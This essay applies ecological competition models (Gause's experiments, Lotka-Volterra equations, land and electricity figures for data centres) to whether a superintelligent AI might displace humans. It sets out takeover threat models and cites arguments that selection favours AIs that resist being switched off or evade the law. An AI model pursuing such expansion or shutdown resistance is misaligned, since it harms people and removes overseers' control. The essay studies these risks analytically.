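# Competition for resources and dependence on the biosphere: how AI would differ from humans as a dominant species

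## How humans put pressure on other species

Humans are the dominant species on Earth. Whether other large animals have land to live on, or survive at all, depends mostly on what people do. Researchers who study AI risk often suggest that a superintelligent AI, meaning a system that outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking, might come to dominate humans as humans dominate animals. If so, the fate of animals may show what humans can expect.

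Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that an unarmed person has no chance against a tiger or a gorilla, yet the survival of both species depends on humans, largely because of human intelligence. They add that much of the harm people have done to other species was not deliberate. Someone who clears an ant colony off the lawn has nothing against ants, and an AI could be just as unconcerned about people. Such an AI would be indifferent, meaning that its goals give human survival no weight, for or against.

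Conclusions about humans may not carry over to AI if the two differ in ways that matter, so we need to work out which features of humans led them to harm other species. Intelligence is clearly part of it, but it mainly explains why people were *able* to push other species aside, not why they did. Between 1980 and 2000 the world lost 100 million hectares of tropical forest, about 42 million of them to cattle ranching in Latin America, according to *Nature’s Dangerous Decline ‘Unprecedented’; Species Extinction Rates ‘Accelerating’* (2019), a summary of a global assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity. The ranchers needed intelligence to clear the forest, but they cleared it because they wanted pasture.

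### What people take

Our World in Data's *Half of the world’s habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024) estimates that farming occupies 44% of the world's habitable land, which excludes glaciers, deserts and other barren ground. Farmland covers 48 million square kilometres, about five times the size of the United States, up from about 4 million a thousand years ago. Pasture and cropland for animal feed make up 80% of it, although meat, dairy and farmed fish supply only 17% of the world's calories and 38% of its protein. Crops that people eat directly take 16%, and biofuels and textiles the remaining 4%. The amount of land people use therefore depends heavily on what they eat, not only on how many of them there are.

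A second measure is biomass, the total weight of all living members of a species or group. Ecologists often use it for comparisons because a headcount would treat a mouse and an elephant alike. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated that humans contain 0.06 gigatonnes of carbon, livestock 0.1 and all wild mammals, including whales, 0.007, or roughly 36%, 60% and 4% of the mammal total. A newer census by Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), *The global biomass of wild mammals*, led to similar shares. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) draws on that census and gives 36% for humans, 59% for livestock and pets, and 5% for wild mammals. Cattle alone make up 38%, more than people.

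The figure for wild mammals is the least certain, because the census had total population counts for only about 6% of land mammal species and estimated the rest with a statistical model. Critics led by Santini used local population densities instead and estimated 55 million tonnes for just 158 species, compared with the census figure of about 20 million tonnes for all wild land mammals. In *Reply to Santini et al.*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue that this method implies population sizes far above the scientific consensus, with about 85% of the weight in ten species. The dispute matters little here, because replacing 20 million tonnes with 55 million would still leave wild mammals at under a tenth of the total weight of mammals.

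Livestock have partly replaced wild mammals, but the total mass of mammals has also grown. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that wild mammal biomass has fallen about sixfold since before the great extinctions of large animals, while the biomass of all mammals, including people and livestock, has risen about fourfold. Fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser and faster-growing crops brought in energy that no earlier mammal could use, and nearly all the gain went to humans and the animals they keep. The early baseline is uncertain. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, a critique of how others have used these numbers, argues that the media and campaign groups have largely ignored that uncertainty. If there were more wild herbivores in the past than the baseline assumes, the true rise is less than fourfold and the true fall more than sixfold.

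Human dominance looks most extreme among mammals. People and livestock hold about 0.16 gigatonnes of the roughly 2 gigatonnes of carbon in all animals, most of which is in arthropods (insects, crustaceans and their relatives) and fish. But humans have affected far more than mammals, and Bar-On and colleagues also report that the total mass of plants is about half what it was before civilisation.

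### Which causes do the most damage

Biologists distinguish the human activities that directly affect other species, called direct drivers of biodiversity loss, from the population growth and rising wealth behind them. IPBES ranked five direct drivers by their global impact so far, from largest to smallest: changes in land and sea use, direct exploitation of organisms (hunting, fishing, logging), climate change, pollution, and invasive species. It also estimated that about 1 million animal and plant species face extinction, many within decades.

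The evidence behind the ranking came out in more detail three years later. Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, screened 45,162 studies and kept the 163 that compared at least two of the five drivers with each other. This design avoids a trap, which is that a driver can look important merely because more people study it. Land and sea use came first, though not significantly ahead of direct exploitation, and both came significantly ahead of climate change and invasive species. Pollution moved up to third. (The review began as part of the IPBES assessment, so the two rankings are not independent confirmations of each other.)

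The order of these pressures differs between land and sea. On land, changes in land use rank significantly ahead of the others. In the oceans, direct exploitation comes first and climate change second. Nearly 30% of the individual comparisons went against the overall ranking.

Food accounts for a large part of both leading drivers. Jaureguiberry and colleagues describe recent land-use change as mainly the expansion and intensification of crop and livestock farming, and direct exploitation as mostly fishing, logging, hunting and the wildlife trade. *LIFE*, a paper that introduces a way of mapping extinction risk from land-cover change, cites figures from the Red List, the standard register of threatened species, showing that agriculture threatens 70% of land vertebrate species and logging 46%. The percentages overlap because a species can face both threats.

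The most widespread threat does not necessarily cause the fastest declines. *Halting predicted vertebrate declines requires tackling multiple drivers of biodiversity loss* (2026) compares trends in vertebrate populations under different threats. Populations exposed to invasive species declined by about 6% a year on average, and those exposed to habitat loss by only 0.4%. The uncertainty ranges are very wide and all include zero, so this ranking is weak evidence. It still bears on AI, because invasive species can do great harm while taking little land, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that AIs could become like an invasive species.

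The second complication is that people were wiping out animals long before they had farms. About half of all land mammal species heavier than 40 kilograms went extinct between roughly 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, and Bar-On and colleagues count human activity among the causes. Our World in Data notes that the extinctions followed people as they spread across the continents, when they probably numbered fewer than 5 million. Whaling is a more recent case. The total mass of wild mammals has fallen from about 200 million tonnes in 1850 to about 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), and marine mammals account for some 90 million of the 140 million tonnes lost. Industrial hunting caused most of that loss, and whalers were after oil at least as much as meat. Farmland is the largest source of pressure today, but hunting can also empty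 a habitat.

### Five kinds of relation between species

Ecologists sort the relations between species by who gains and who loses.

| Relation | What happens | Animal example |
|---|---|---|
| Competition by using up a resource | Both species need the same thing, and what one takes the other cannot have | Feral goats on the Galápagos Islands eat the plants that giant tortoises feed on |
| Competition by direct interference | One species keeps the other away from a resource by force or threat | Wolves in Yellowstone chase off and kill coyotes, mostly without eating them |
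| Predation | One species kills and eats the other | Lynx live on snowshoe hares, and lynx numbers fall when hares become scarce |
| Amensalism | One species harms the other without gaining or losing by the harm | An elephant walking to water crushes beetles underfoot |
| Mutualism | Both populations benefit | Cleaner wrasse feed on the parasites of larger fish, which are rid of them |

Humans do all five. A wheat field uses up ground that wild plants and animals lived on. A herder who shoots wolves to protect sheep is interfering directly. Fishing is predation. Climate change is closer to amensalism, at least from the point of view of the person driving the car, who neither gains nor loses anything noticeable when a distant coral reef dies. Cattle are the odd case. In the ecologist's sense their relation with people looks like mutualism, because both populations have grown enormously. But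 that sense counts only numbers, and is silent on how the individual cow fares. (If an AI ever kept humans because they were useful, the same gap between numbers and welfare would matter a great deal.)

A householder who wants the lawn is in mild competition for space with the ant colony on it, though the case resembles amensalism because the householder bears the ants no ill will. Similarly, an AI that wanted the land people live on would have a reason to remove them even without hostility. If it wanted nothing there, any harm would have to be a side effect of something it did elsewhere.

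Competition also requires that the shared resource be limiting, meaning that a shortage of it stops a population from growing. People and deer both breathe oxygen, but they don't compete for it because neither leaves the other short. In many woods, pied flycatchers, small birds that nest in tree holes, have enough insects to support a larger population but too few holes. Extra insects would do little for their numbers, while nest boxes can raise them quickly. A rival species that took the holes would therefore hurt the flycatchers badly, while one that took some of the spare insects would hardly affect them. The strength of competition thus depends on which resource limits each species and how much of it the other takes, and ecologists have equations that describe this.

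### Eating from the land and needing it alive

People need food, and nearly all of it grows on land or comes from the sea. They also need the biosphere, meaning all living things on Earth together with the air, water and soil they interact with. Working ecosystems supply people with pollination, clean water, fertile soil and a stable climate, which ecologists call ecosystem services. An AI runs on hardware and electricity, so it would not itself need food or the biosphere.

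Food production is the largest source of human pressure on other species, and most of that pressure would disappear if the dominant species did not eat. An AI has no use of its own for 48 million square kilometres of pasture and cropland, or for fish. If food limits people and the AI does not need it, the two might share a planet much as people and deer share oxygen. This is a reason to expect weaker pressure from an AI than humans have put on animals, but it applies only to food. People also cut down forests for timber and hunted whales for oil, and an AI could want materials, space or energy just as much. Its electricity has to be generated somewhere, and a solar farm can cover a field as completely as wheat does.

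Losing the second trait, dependence on the biosphere, would have the opposite effect. When people ruin an ecosystem, some of the harm comes back to them, as it does to lynx when the hares run out. Fishers who empty a sea have no fish the next year, and farmers who lose their pollinators lose part of the crop. This feedback is often slow and often falls on someone other than the person who did the damage, and it did not stop whalers from depleting whale populations. But it gives people a selfish reason to stop at some point, even if they care nothing for other species. An AI that needed no living things would have no such reason. It could poison a river or change the air without harming itself, even if people downstream lost their water.

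If AI became the dominant species, humans would be in the position gorillas are in now, exposed to whatever a stronger party does to their habitat. People who clear forests are mostly not targeting gorillas, but their own need for rain, soil and some of the trees gives gorillas a little accidental protection. An indifferent AI would give humans no such protection unless it needed something that also keeps humans alive.

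## When two populations need the same resource

Ecologists have a simple model of how much one population limits another's growth. The best-known tests of it took place in Moscow in the 1930s, using pond organisms in glass tubes. Nothing in the model is specific to eating or biology, so it can also describe people and machines that use the same land, power or metal.

### Gause's tubes

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause compared two species of *Paramecium*, single-celled organisms that swim in fresh water and eat bacteria. *P. aurelia* cells have about 39% of the volume of *P. caudatum* cells. Each tube held 5 cubic centimetres of salt solution at 26 °C and started with 20 cells of one species or 20 of each. Every day for 25 days, Gause spun the tubes in a centrifuge to sink the cells, replaced the liquid with fresh liquid containing a fixed dose of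 bacteria, and counted and discarded the cells in a tenth of the tube. The bacteria could not multiply in the solution, so the cells had a fixed daily supply of food. Gause wanted this because it resembles nature, where sunlight arrives at a steady rate.

When Gause grew *Paramecium caudatum* and *Paramecium aurelia* separately, each multiplied quickly and then levelled off. When he grew them together, both increased for about eight days, until they were eating all the food. Then *P. aurelia* kept growing while *P. caudatum* dwindled. To make sure that food was the limit, Gause repeated the experiment in a solution that suited the cells better and held fewer of the bacteria they ate. Doubling the bacteria roughly doubled each species when it grew alone (from 64 to 137 units of volume for *P. caudatum*, and from 105 to 195 for *P. aurelia*), which confirmed that food was the limit. *P. aurelia*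 again displaced *P. caudatum*, without attacking it.

According to the principle of competitive exclusion, two species that depend on the same limiting resource cannot live together indefinitely, because whichever has a steady advantage ends up with all of it. Which species has the advantage can depend on the conditions. In later work with two colleagues, Gause found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster when the water was free of a harmful bacterium's waste, while *P. aurelia* tolerated the waste better. Competition for food would therefore favour *P. caudatum*, and a build-up of waste would favour *P. aurelia*.

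One pair did coexist. *The Principles of Biocoenology*, a later review by Gause, describes tubes that held *P. aurelia* and a third species, *P. bursaria*. *P. aurelia* had the advantage in the upper water, where it was better at eating suspended bacteria, and *P. bursaria* had the advantage at the bottom, where it was better at eating settled yeast. After a disturbance, the mixture tended to return to the same proportions, though not always, because *P. aurelia* was sensitive to the waste of *P. bursaria*. Other accounts name *P. caudatum* as the species that coexisted with *P. bursaria*. One of them, the Macmillan textbook figure *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, also explains the coexistence by diet.

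Diet may not be the whole explanation. *P. bursaria* carries green algae inside its body and can use the sugars they make. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* reports an experiment that compared *P. bursaria* with and without its algae, alongside other bacteria-eaters. Both competitors survived when *P. bursaria* had its algae, but one excluded the other when it did not. So a population with its own source of energy may be able to live beside a rival that eats the same food.

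### The equations

The mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra worked out the equations in the 1920s and 1930s. Here they are for people and machines:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = r_H H\,\frac{K_H - H - \alpha M}{K_H}$$

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = r_M M\,\frac{K_M - M - \beta H}{K_M}$$

- $H$ is the number of people and $M$ the number of machine units. A unit can be a chip, a robot or a whole data centre, as long as the choice stays the same throughout.
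- $dH/dt$ and $dM/dt$ are the rates at which these numbers change over time $t$.
- $r_H$ and $r_M$ are the growth rates that each population would have with unlimited room.
- $K_H$ and $K_M$ are the carrying capacities, the largest populations that people and machines could each sustain if the other were absent.
- $\alpha$ is the competition coefficient of machines on people, meaning the number of people whose room one machine unit takes up.
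- $\beta$ is the reverse, the number of machine units whose room one person takes up.

The fraction in each equation is the share of the room still free. Each person takes up one place in the room for people, and each machine unit takes up $\alpha$ places. Gause explains that $\alpha$ is zero when two species live in separate niches (the particular resources and places each species uses), close to 1 when they use the same niche in much the same way, and large when one of them is wasteful.

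To find out whether people persist, suppose that machines have filled the world to their own capacity, so $M = K_M$, and that only a few people are left, so $H$ is close to zero. The top of the first fraction is then $K_H - \alpha K_M$. If that number is positive, the few people multiply. If it is negative, they die out. People can therefore always recover as long as

$$K_H > \alpha K_M$$

In words, human carrying capacity must exceed the competition coefficient times the machine carrying capacity. By the same reasoning, the condition for machines is $K_M > \beta K_H$. Each condition can hold or fail, so there are four possible outcomes.

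| | Machines can recover ($K_M > \beta K_H$) | Machines cannot recover ($K_M < \beta K_H$) |
|---|---|---|
| **People can recover** ($K_H > \alpha K_M$) | Both persist | People exclude machines |
| **People cannot recover** ($K_H < \alpha K_M$) | Machines exclude people | Whichever is well established first excludes the other |

In the bottom right cell, people have an advantage for as long as they remain the established population. But this case requires $\alpha\beta$ to be greater than 1, meaning that each side reduces the other's growth more than its own. Competing for the same resource does not have this effect without interference, such as laws that forbid new data centres or people switching machines off.

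In Gause's second experiment, two populations shared one resource. A unit of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*, so the coefficients were 1.64 in one direction and 0.61 in the other, and their product is 1. The recovery condition for *P. caudatum* compares its capacity of 64 with 0.61 × 105, which is also 64. On these numbers the species tie, and any mixture of them should last. But Gause's counting destroyed a tenth of the cells each day, which favoured *P. aurelia*. Its potential growth rate was 1.12 a day against 0.79 for *P. caudatum*, so it replaced its losses faster and took some of its rival's food in the process. If people and machines were similarly matched, shocks that hit both equally would favour whichever replaced its losses faster.

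Mühlbauer, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *gauseR*, refitted these simple equations to some of Gause's data and got close matches, but they could not make the equations fit a well-known experiment with predatory mites. They also point out that the equations assume no particular mechanism, so we can use them for machines, but we cannot derive $\alpha$ from them. $\alpha$ can also change over time. In Gause's tubes, *P. aurelia* helped *P. caudatum* grow for the first few days and held it back only once food ran short.

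### Who can live on the least

The American ecologist David Tilman proposed a rule that does say which side wins. Suppose a population of size $N$ lives on a resource, $R$ is the amount of the resource that is available, and

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = N\,(g(R) - m)$$

where $g(R)$ is the birth rate at that level of the resource and $m$ is the death rate. There is some level, written $R^*$, at which births exactly replace deaths. Above $R^*$ the population grows, and as it grows it uses up more of the resource. When two populations share the resource, the one with the lower $R^*$ is still growing when the other starts to shrink, and it drives the resource down to a level on which the other cannot live. The winner is the population that can get by on the lowest resource level. Two populations that share two resources can coexist only if each has the lower $R^*$ on one of them.

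When the shared resource is land, farmers can maintain their numbers only if each family has enough fertile, watered ground to feed itself. Machines that run on solar panels need no soil or rain, so they could expand onto land where no farmer could live, and keep expanding after land had become too scarce for farmers. That suggests a lower $R^*$ for machines. But if chips wore out in a few years and took a lot of energy and materials to replace, machines would need a large supply of both just to maintain their numbers, and their $R^*$ might be higher than ours. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger, though I'd expect an AI that could run its own factories to reduce the energy and materials needed for replacement, since that would be one of its first priorities.

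### A small overlap times a large number

Suppose that the Earth could support $K_H$ = 10 billion people without machines, and that each machine unit takes up as much room as $\alpha$ = 0.02 of a person, so 50 units displace one person. If the number of machines stays fixed at $M$, the human population settles at $K_H - \alpha M$, and every unit lowers it by the same amount. The population would be 8 billion with 100 billion units and 2 billion with 400 billion. Even with this small effect per unit, 500 billion units would leave no room for people.

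Total pressure is therefore overlap times scale, and neither number means much alone because both depend on the unit we count. If we count buildings that hold a thousand units each, the coefficient rises from 0.02 to 20 and the threshold falls from 500 billion to 500 million, but the product is the same.

If machines multiply exponentially, a lower overlap therefore protects people less than one might expect. The table starts with 1 billion units and shows how many times the number must double before people have no room left.

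| Competition coefficient | Machine units that leave no room for people | Doublings from 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 100 billion | 6.6 |
| 0.02 | 500 billion | 9.0 |
| 0.002 | 5 trillion | 12.3 |

If the number doubled every two years (an assumption for illustration), a coefficient of 0.02 would leave about 18 years. Cutting the coefficient to 0.002 would add less than 7 years.

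Growth can stop earlier. If machine carrying capacity is only 100 billion units, then with a coefficient of 0.02 people keep most of their room forever, however fast the machines reach that limit. The outcome therefore depends heavily on $K_M$, and hence on how much land and power each unit needs. But technology can raise a carrying capacity, as fossil fuels and fertiliser did for humans and their livestock, and an AI that was good at engineering would presumably raise its own.

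### The case that people and machines barely overlap

The optimistic view is that $\alpha$ is so close to zero that scale hardly matters. Listing what each side needs makes the appeal clear.

| | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Food | Electricity |
| Air | Oxygen | None, and oxygen corrodes metal |
| Temperature | Mild | Cold is useful for cooling |
| Water | Fresh water for drinking and crops | Some for cooling, or none with other designs |
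| Ground | Fertile, with rain | Any firm ground, including desert |
| Materials | Mostly carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen | Silicon, copper, aluminium and rarer metals |

On this view, a computer would run best somewhere cold, dry and airless, where nobody wants to live. An AI that needs copper or sunlight can get them in many places, so it has no reason to fight people for what it can get more easily elsewhere. It would fight only over a resource scarce and valuable enough to justify the losses. Most of what people care about, such as orchards and oxygen, would not meet that condition.

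I think this is right about food but wrong about overlap in general. A cow eats grass and a monkey eats fruit, so their diets hardly overlap, but monkeys still lose their home when ranchers clear a forest for pasture. The monkeys are limited by the amount of forested land, and the ranchers want that land. To estimate $\alpha$ for people and machines, we therefore have to ask what limits people and how much of that a machine takes, and a table like the one above is little help. Growing food takes land, sunlight and water. A solar farm uses land and sunlight, and some ways of cooling computers use water.

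Gause quotes the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who argued that living things compete for the usable energy that flows from the hot sun to the cold earth, not for raw materials, which are plentiful in air, water and soil. If that's correct, energy is the row that matters most, and food and electricity are both uses of the same sunlight.

A population can also limit a rival's growth without consuming anything the rival needs. Gause grew the yeasts *Saccharomyces* and *Schizosaccharomyces* together and found that one unit of *Schizosaccharomyces* reduced the other's room for growth as much as 3.15 units of *Saccharomyces* itself. Sugar consumption did not explain this, because alcohol stopped growth while there was still sugar left. *Schizosaccharomyces* produced about 2.2 times as much alcohol per unit of volume, and Gause suspected that other waste products accounted for the gap between 2.2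 and 3.15. With more oxygen the yeasts relied less on fermentation, and the coefficient fell to 1.25, exactly the ratio of their alcohol production.

The argument about the effort and risk of fighting has two further problems. First, one population can exclude another without a fight. *P. aurelia* never attacked *P. caudatum*, and an AI could exclude farmers by buying farmland at a price they couldn't match. Second, the effort and risk of a fight depend on how strong each side is. A lawn is neither scarce nor especially valuable, but a householder still clears the ants off it because doing so takes almost no effort. As an AI became more powerful relative to people, more things would be worth taking from them.

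### Could they settle in different places?

Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs* (2026), an essay written with Anthropic's model Claude, accepts that people and AIs compete for land. AIs would want it for solar panels and people want it for farming, so people "risk being paneled out". In the extreme case, panels would cover the whole planet and nothing biological would survive. But Bardi thinks people and AIs could end up in different places, as trees and grasses do. Both plants live on sunlight, and trees shade out grass where they grow well. Above the treeline it is too cold for trees, so grass grows there without competition from them.

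For AIs the boundary would follow the sun. Bardi lists the regions where solar panels do badly:

- tropical wet forests, where cloud cuts the sunlight by 40 to 60%, humidity degrades the panels and living things grow on them
- latitudes above about 60 degrees, with low sun and snow
- coasts under persistent cloud, and belts with an active monsoon.

Solar panels do best in deserts such as the Sahara, the Atacama and the Gobi, where few people have ever lived. Bardi estimates, without giving a source, that 30 to 40% of the Earth's ice-free land is bad for solar power but decent for people.

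This argument is better than the one from diet because it concerns the resource that both populations would use. In Tilman's terms, they could coexist if machines have the lower $R^*$ in deserts and people have the lower $R^*$ in rainy regions. The regional pattern is real, since clouds reduce the output of solar panels.

Trees cannot grow above the treeline, but solar panels still work under clouds, and a panel in a wet forest produces roughly half as much power as one in a sunny region. This lower output does not in itself protect people. If a region yields half the power per hectare, it supports half as many machine units, but each unit needs twice the land and displaces twice as many people. $K_M$ halves, $\alpha$ doubles, and $\alpha K_M$ is unchanged. Clouds protect people only where they make panels not worth building, which depends on how cheap panels are and how much the AI wants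 the extra power. If panels became cheaper, they would be worth building in more of the places where people live.

Bardi concedes that machines could cover these regions with solar panels too, but he thinks they would put their panels in space instead. The division of land between machines and people therefore holds only if space is a better place for panels than a cloudy field. His picture of human life is also fairly bleak. AIs would have mined the ore that people left behind, and a smaller human population would recycle metal from the ruins of the old civilisation, perhaps with only farming technology. In the model's terms, both populations persist, but $K_H$ is much lower than it is today.

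### Selection for the ones that expand

Even if most AIs found it more efficient to stay in the desert, people would still have to worry about the rest. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gave an early explanation. Natural selection can happen without genes, as long as individuals vary, each generation somewhat resembles the last, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions, because companies and armies will want different systems, developers will build new systems from old ones, and customers will copy some designs more than others.

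He expects this process to favour "selfish" systems, meaning those whose behaviour spreads their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. In one of his examples, an AI so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance is more likely to remain in use than one that is easy to switch off. Similarly, an AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", and will tend to outperform it.

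Expansion into human land fits the same pattern. If 99 out of 100 AI systems kept off it and grew by 5% a year, while the remaining one used it and grew by 10%, the expanders would make up half of all systems after about 99 years. At growth rates of 50% and 100%, this would take about 16 years. Human land would then be protected only while the systems that keep off it remained the majority.

This argument depends on premises one can reasonably doubt. Hendrycks argues mostly from evolutionary theory and invented scenarios, and from the observation that competition has already pushed developers from transparent programs towards opaque ones that perform better. At present, people do most of the selecting. As Bardi notes, they rate outputs and choose which models to deploy, so the AIs that spread are those people find useful, profitable and safe enough. Hendrycks answers that a system that only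 seems useful will spread as well as one that is, and that competition will lead people to hand over more of the decisions.

I find the premise about variation more doubtful. Selection can only work on differences that exist. Unlike animals, which cannot choose their offspring's genes, an AI could copy its goals exactly, so one that wanted to leave people their land could build successors that wanted the same. If a single AI or a close alliance controlled nearly everything, there might be no expansionist AIs to select. Hendrycks thinks many different AIs are more likely, because specialised systems do better than one general system and a sudden jump to a single all-powerful AI seems implausible to him.

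My arithmetic about growth rates assumes that the restrained majority lets the expanders carry on, but even with many AIs, the majority could intervene. Hendrycks acknowledges that global coordination could prevent the competitive struggle, and he proposes constraints on what AIs may do and institutions that reward cooperation. People, or AIs acting for them, could enforce a boundary on land use as states now enforce property rights. That would be far easier when the expanders are one system in a hundred than after they have grown to half.

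## Electricity, farmland and food

How much room machines leave for people depends on how much land each machine needs, and most of that land would probably be used to generate its electricity. Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and much of the internet, already use as much electricity as a large country, yet the land needed to generate it is equal to a tiny fraction of the world's farmland.

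### What data centres use today

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is about 1.7% of the world total of 28,600 TWh given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026). *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, gives a slightly lower estimate of 448 TWh for 2025. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) reports a forecast of 565 TWh for 2026, up from 447 TWh in 2025. For 2030, the IEA projects 950 TWh and the United Nations University report projects 945 TWh.

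All of this demand comes from people using AI and other online services. Aczel and colleagues attribute only about 20% of it to AI. Of AI's share, 80 to 90% goes on answering users rather than training new models, and OpenAI's ChatGPT alone handles an estimated 2.5 billion prompts a day. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, but the major providers' active users tripled in the past year, and newer uses such as video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer. Because the demand comes from people, we can't infer from these figures how much electricity an AI would want for its own purposes, though we can learn from them how much land and water a computer takes.

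Aczel and colleagues estimate that generating the electricity for data centres in 2025 took 6,900 square kilometres of land and 4.5 trillion litres of water. They expect more than 14,500 square kilometres and 9.3 trillion litres by 2030. The 2025 land figure is about one part in 7,000 of the 48 million square kilometres that people farm. The 2025 water figure is less than 0.2% of the very roughly 2,800 trillion litres that farmers withdraw each year.

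### Disputes over fields, water and bills

Data centres cluster, so they can matter a great deal to one county even though they take up a tiny share of the world's land. The University of Illinois publication *farmdoc daily* reports that a modern AI data centre needs 500 to 800 acres and that many rural ones stand on farmland. *The US Data Center Boom Is Feeding on the Nation's Agricultural Crisis* (Graddy-Lovelace, 2026) reports satellite research showing that nearly one in five of the data centres operating in late 2026 are on land that people farmed or ranched in 2008. More than a third of those planned or under construction displace farmland.

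Data centres still take up little land compared with farming. More than 1,300 operate in the United States, according to CBS News' *Data centers are changing America's landscape, report says* (2026). If each covered 800 acres, which most don't, they would take about a million acres, or roughly 0.1% of American farmland. In Texas, three large projects will use at least 16,000 acres, The Texas Tribune (2026) reports. The state converted more than 1.8 million acres of farmland to other uses between 2017 and 2022, so the three projects equal about 16 days of loss at that rate. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, objects to where developers are building. Part of his worry would apply to any building. Higgins and Nelson point out in *Balancing Data Center Growth with American Agriculture*, a paper from the American Farm Bureau, that land rarely goes back to farming once it has been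 developed.

Local opposition sometimes stops a data centre. AgWeb's *Land Rush* reports that residents of Henderson County, Texas, in effect rejected one and the developer withdrew. They gave up few permanent jobs but a lot of tax income, since reports of $20 million to more than $150 million a year per project are not unusual.

Disputes over electricity prices are harder to judge. The IEA describes data centres as a flashpoint for public anger about energy bills, but finds that they can raise or lower prices. Where supply is tight, a large new customer makes more power stations and lines necessary, and other customers may pay for some of them. Where there is spare capacity, a new data centre helps to cover fixed costs, and the average price can fall. Data centres are built faster than power stations and often reserve bigger grid connections than they use at first, so utilities can easily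 build too much or too little. The effects of water use also depend on location, because data centres have a global share of only 0.2% but can still compete with farmers who draw on the same aquifer.

### How much land a machine economy would need

Plants are poor collectors of solar energy. They can absorb only about half of the energy in sunlight, and the chemistry that makes sugar loses most of that, so even an ideal crop would store only around 5%. Real crops usually store about 1% during the growing season. The share that becomes food over a whole year is lower still, because the field is bare for part of the year and people eat only the grain or the root.

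Commercial solar panels convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity. In a sunny region the ground receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day, night and the seasons, so a panel produces about 40. A solar farm produces only about 10 watts per square metre of land, because it needs gaps between the rows so that the panels don't shade one another, and it loses some power to heat and wiring. This average power per square metre of land is called power density. Today's mix of power sources has a slightly lower power density of 7.4 watts per square metre, calculated by dividing the electricity by the land in Aczel and colleagues' estimate.

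Here is the land sum at 10 watts:

| Electricity use | Average power | Land needed | Share of farmland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres in 2025 (485 TWh) | 55 gigawatts | 5,500 km² | 0.01% |
| Data centres in 2030 (950 TWh) | 108 gigawatts | 10,800 km² | 0.02% |
| The whole world in 2025 (28,600 TWh) | 3,300 gigawatts | 330,000 km² | 0.7% |
| Panels on all farmland | 480,000 gigawatts | 48 million km² | 100% |

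Data-centre electricity demand would have to double about 13 times before the solar panels supplying it filled all the farmland. After ten doublings, the panels would cover 12% of farmland, and the next three would take almost all the rest.

On the IEA's projection, demand doubles about every five years, so 13 doublings would take 65 years. At the 26% annual growth forecast for 2026, they would take about 39. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, and if AI's fifth of the total kept growing at that rate, AI alone would fill the farmland in about 26 years. These are extrapolations, not forecasts. The end point is nearly 150 times the electricity the whole world uses now, and the IEA already sees shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections slowing the build-out. People would have no use for most of that power, but a population of machines that built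 more machines might.

A field covered with solar panels would supply a machine with far more energy than the same field supplies to a person as food. A human body runs on about 100 watts. The 16% of farmland that grows crops for people to eat directly supplies most of the world's calories, and at that rate a person could live on plants from about 1,100 square metres. Panels on the same ground would produce about 11 kilowatts, or 110 times as much energy as the food. All farmland, including poor pasture, comes to about 5,900 square metres per person, and panels on that area would produce nearly 60 kilowatts.

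These ratios assume that people keep eating crops. Some bacteria can live on hydrogen, which electricity can split from water, and companies already make edible protein from them. If a tenth of the electricity ended up as food energy, feeding one person would take one kilowatt, or about 100 square metres of panels. People would then need electricity for their food, as the machines do to run, but they would need much less land than they do now.

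### Deserts, reactors and minerals

Deserts are the best places for solar panels and could absorb much of the growth in data centres' electricity demand first. Data is easy to send over long distances, so the computers can sit next to the panels. The Sahara alone covers about 9 million square kilometres. Data-centre demand would have to double nearly 11 times from today's level to fill it with panels, and no farmland would be needed until then.

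But if machine demand keeps growing exponentially, deserts delay the loss of farmland very little. Once the Sahara was full, the next doubling would need a second Sahara, and 2.6 doublings would take all the world's farmland. Other deserts would add only a fraction of a doubling. Deserts therefore protect people well only if machine demand levels off somewhere below a thousand times today's.

Nuclear power would save more land. A one-gigawatt plant occupies a few square kilometres, so it produces roughly 300 watts per square metre, not counting mines. At that density, today's data centres would need less than 200 square kilometres. The thirtyfold saving would allow about five more doublings of their electricity use on the same land. Fusion, if it becomes commercially viable, should need about as little land and would have far more fuel. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge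 of artificial superintelligence*, cautions that nobody yet knows whether a controlled fusion plant can return much more energy than it takes to build and run. Waste heat from so much power would also become a limit long before the land ran out.

A compact energy source wouldn't necessarily spare farmland, though, because a machine economy would use whichever source was cheapest. If solar panels on a wheat field cost less per kilowatt-hour than a reactor, some builders would choose the wheat field, even if there were plenty of room for reactors elsewhere.

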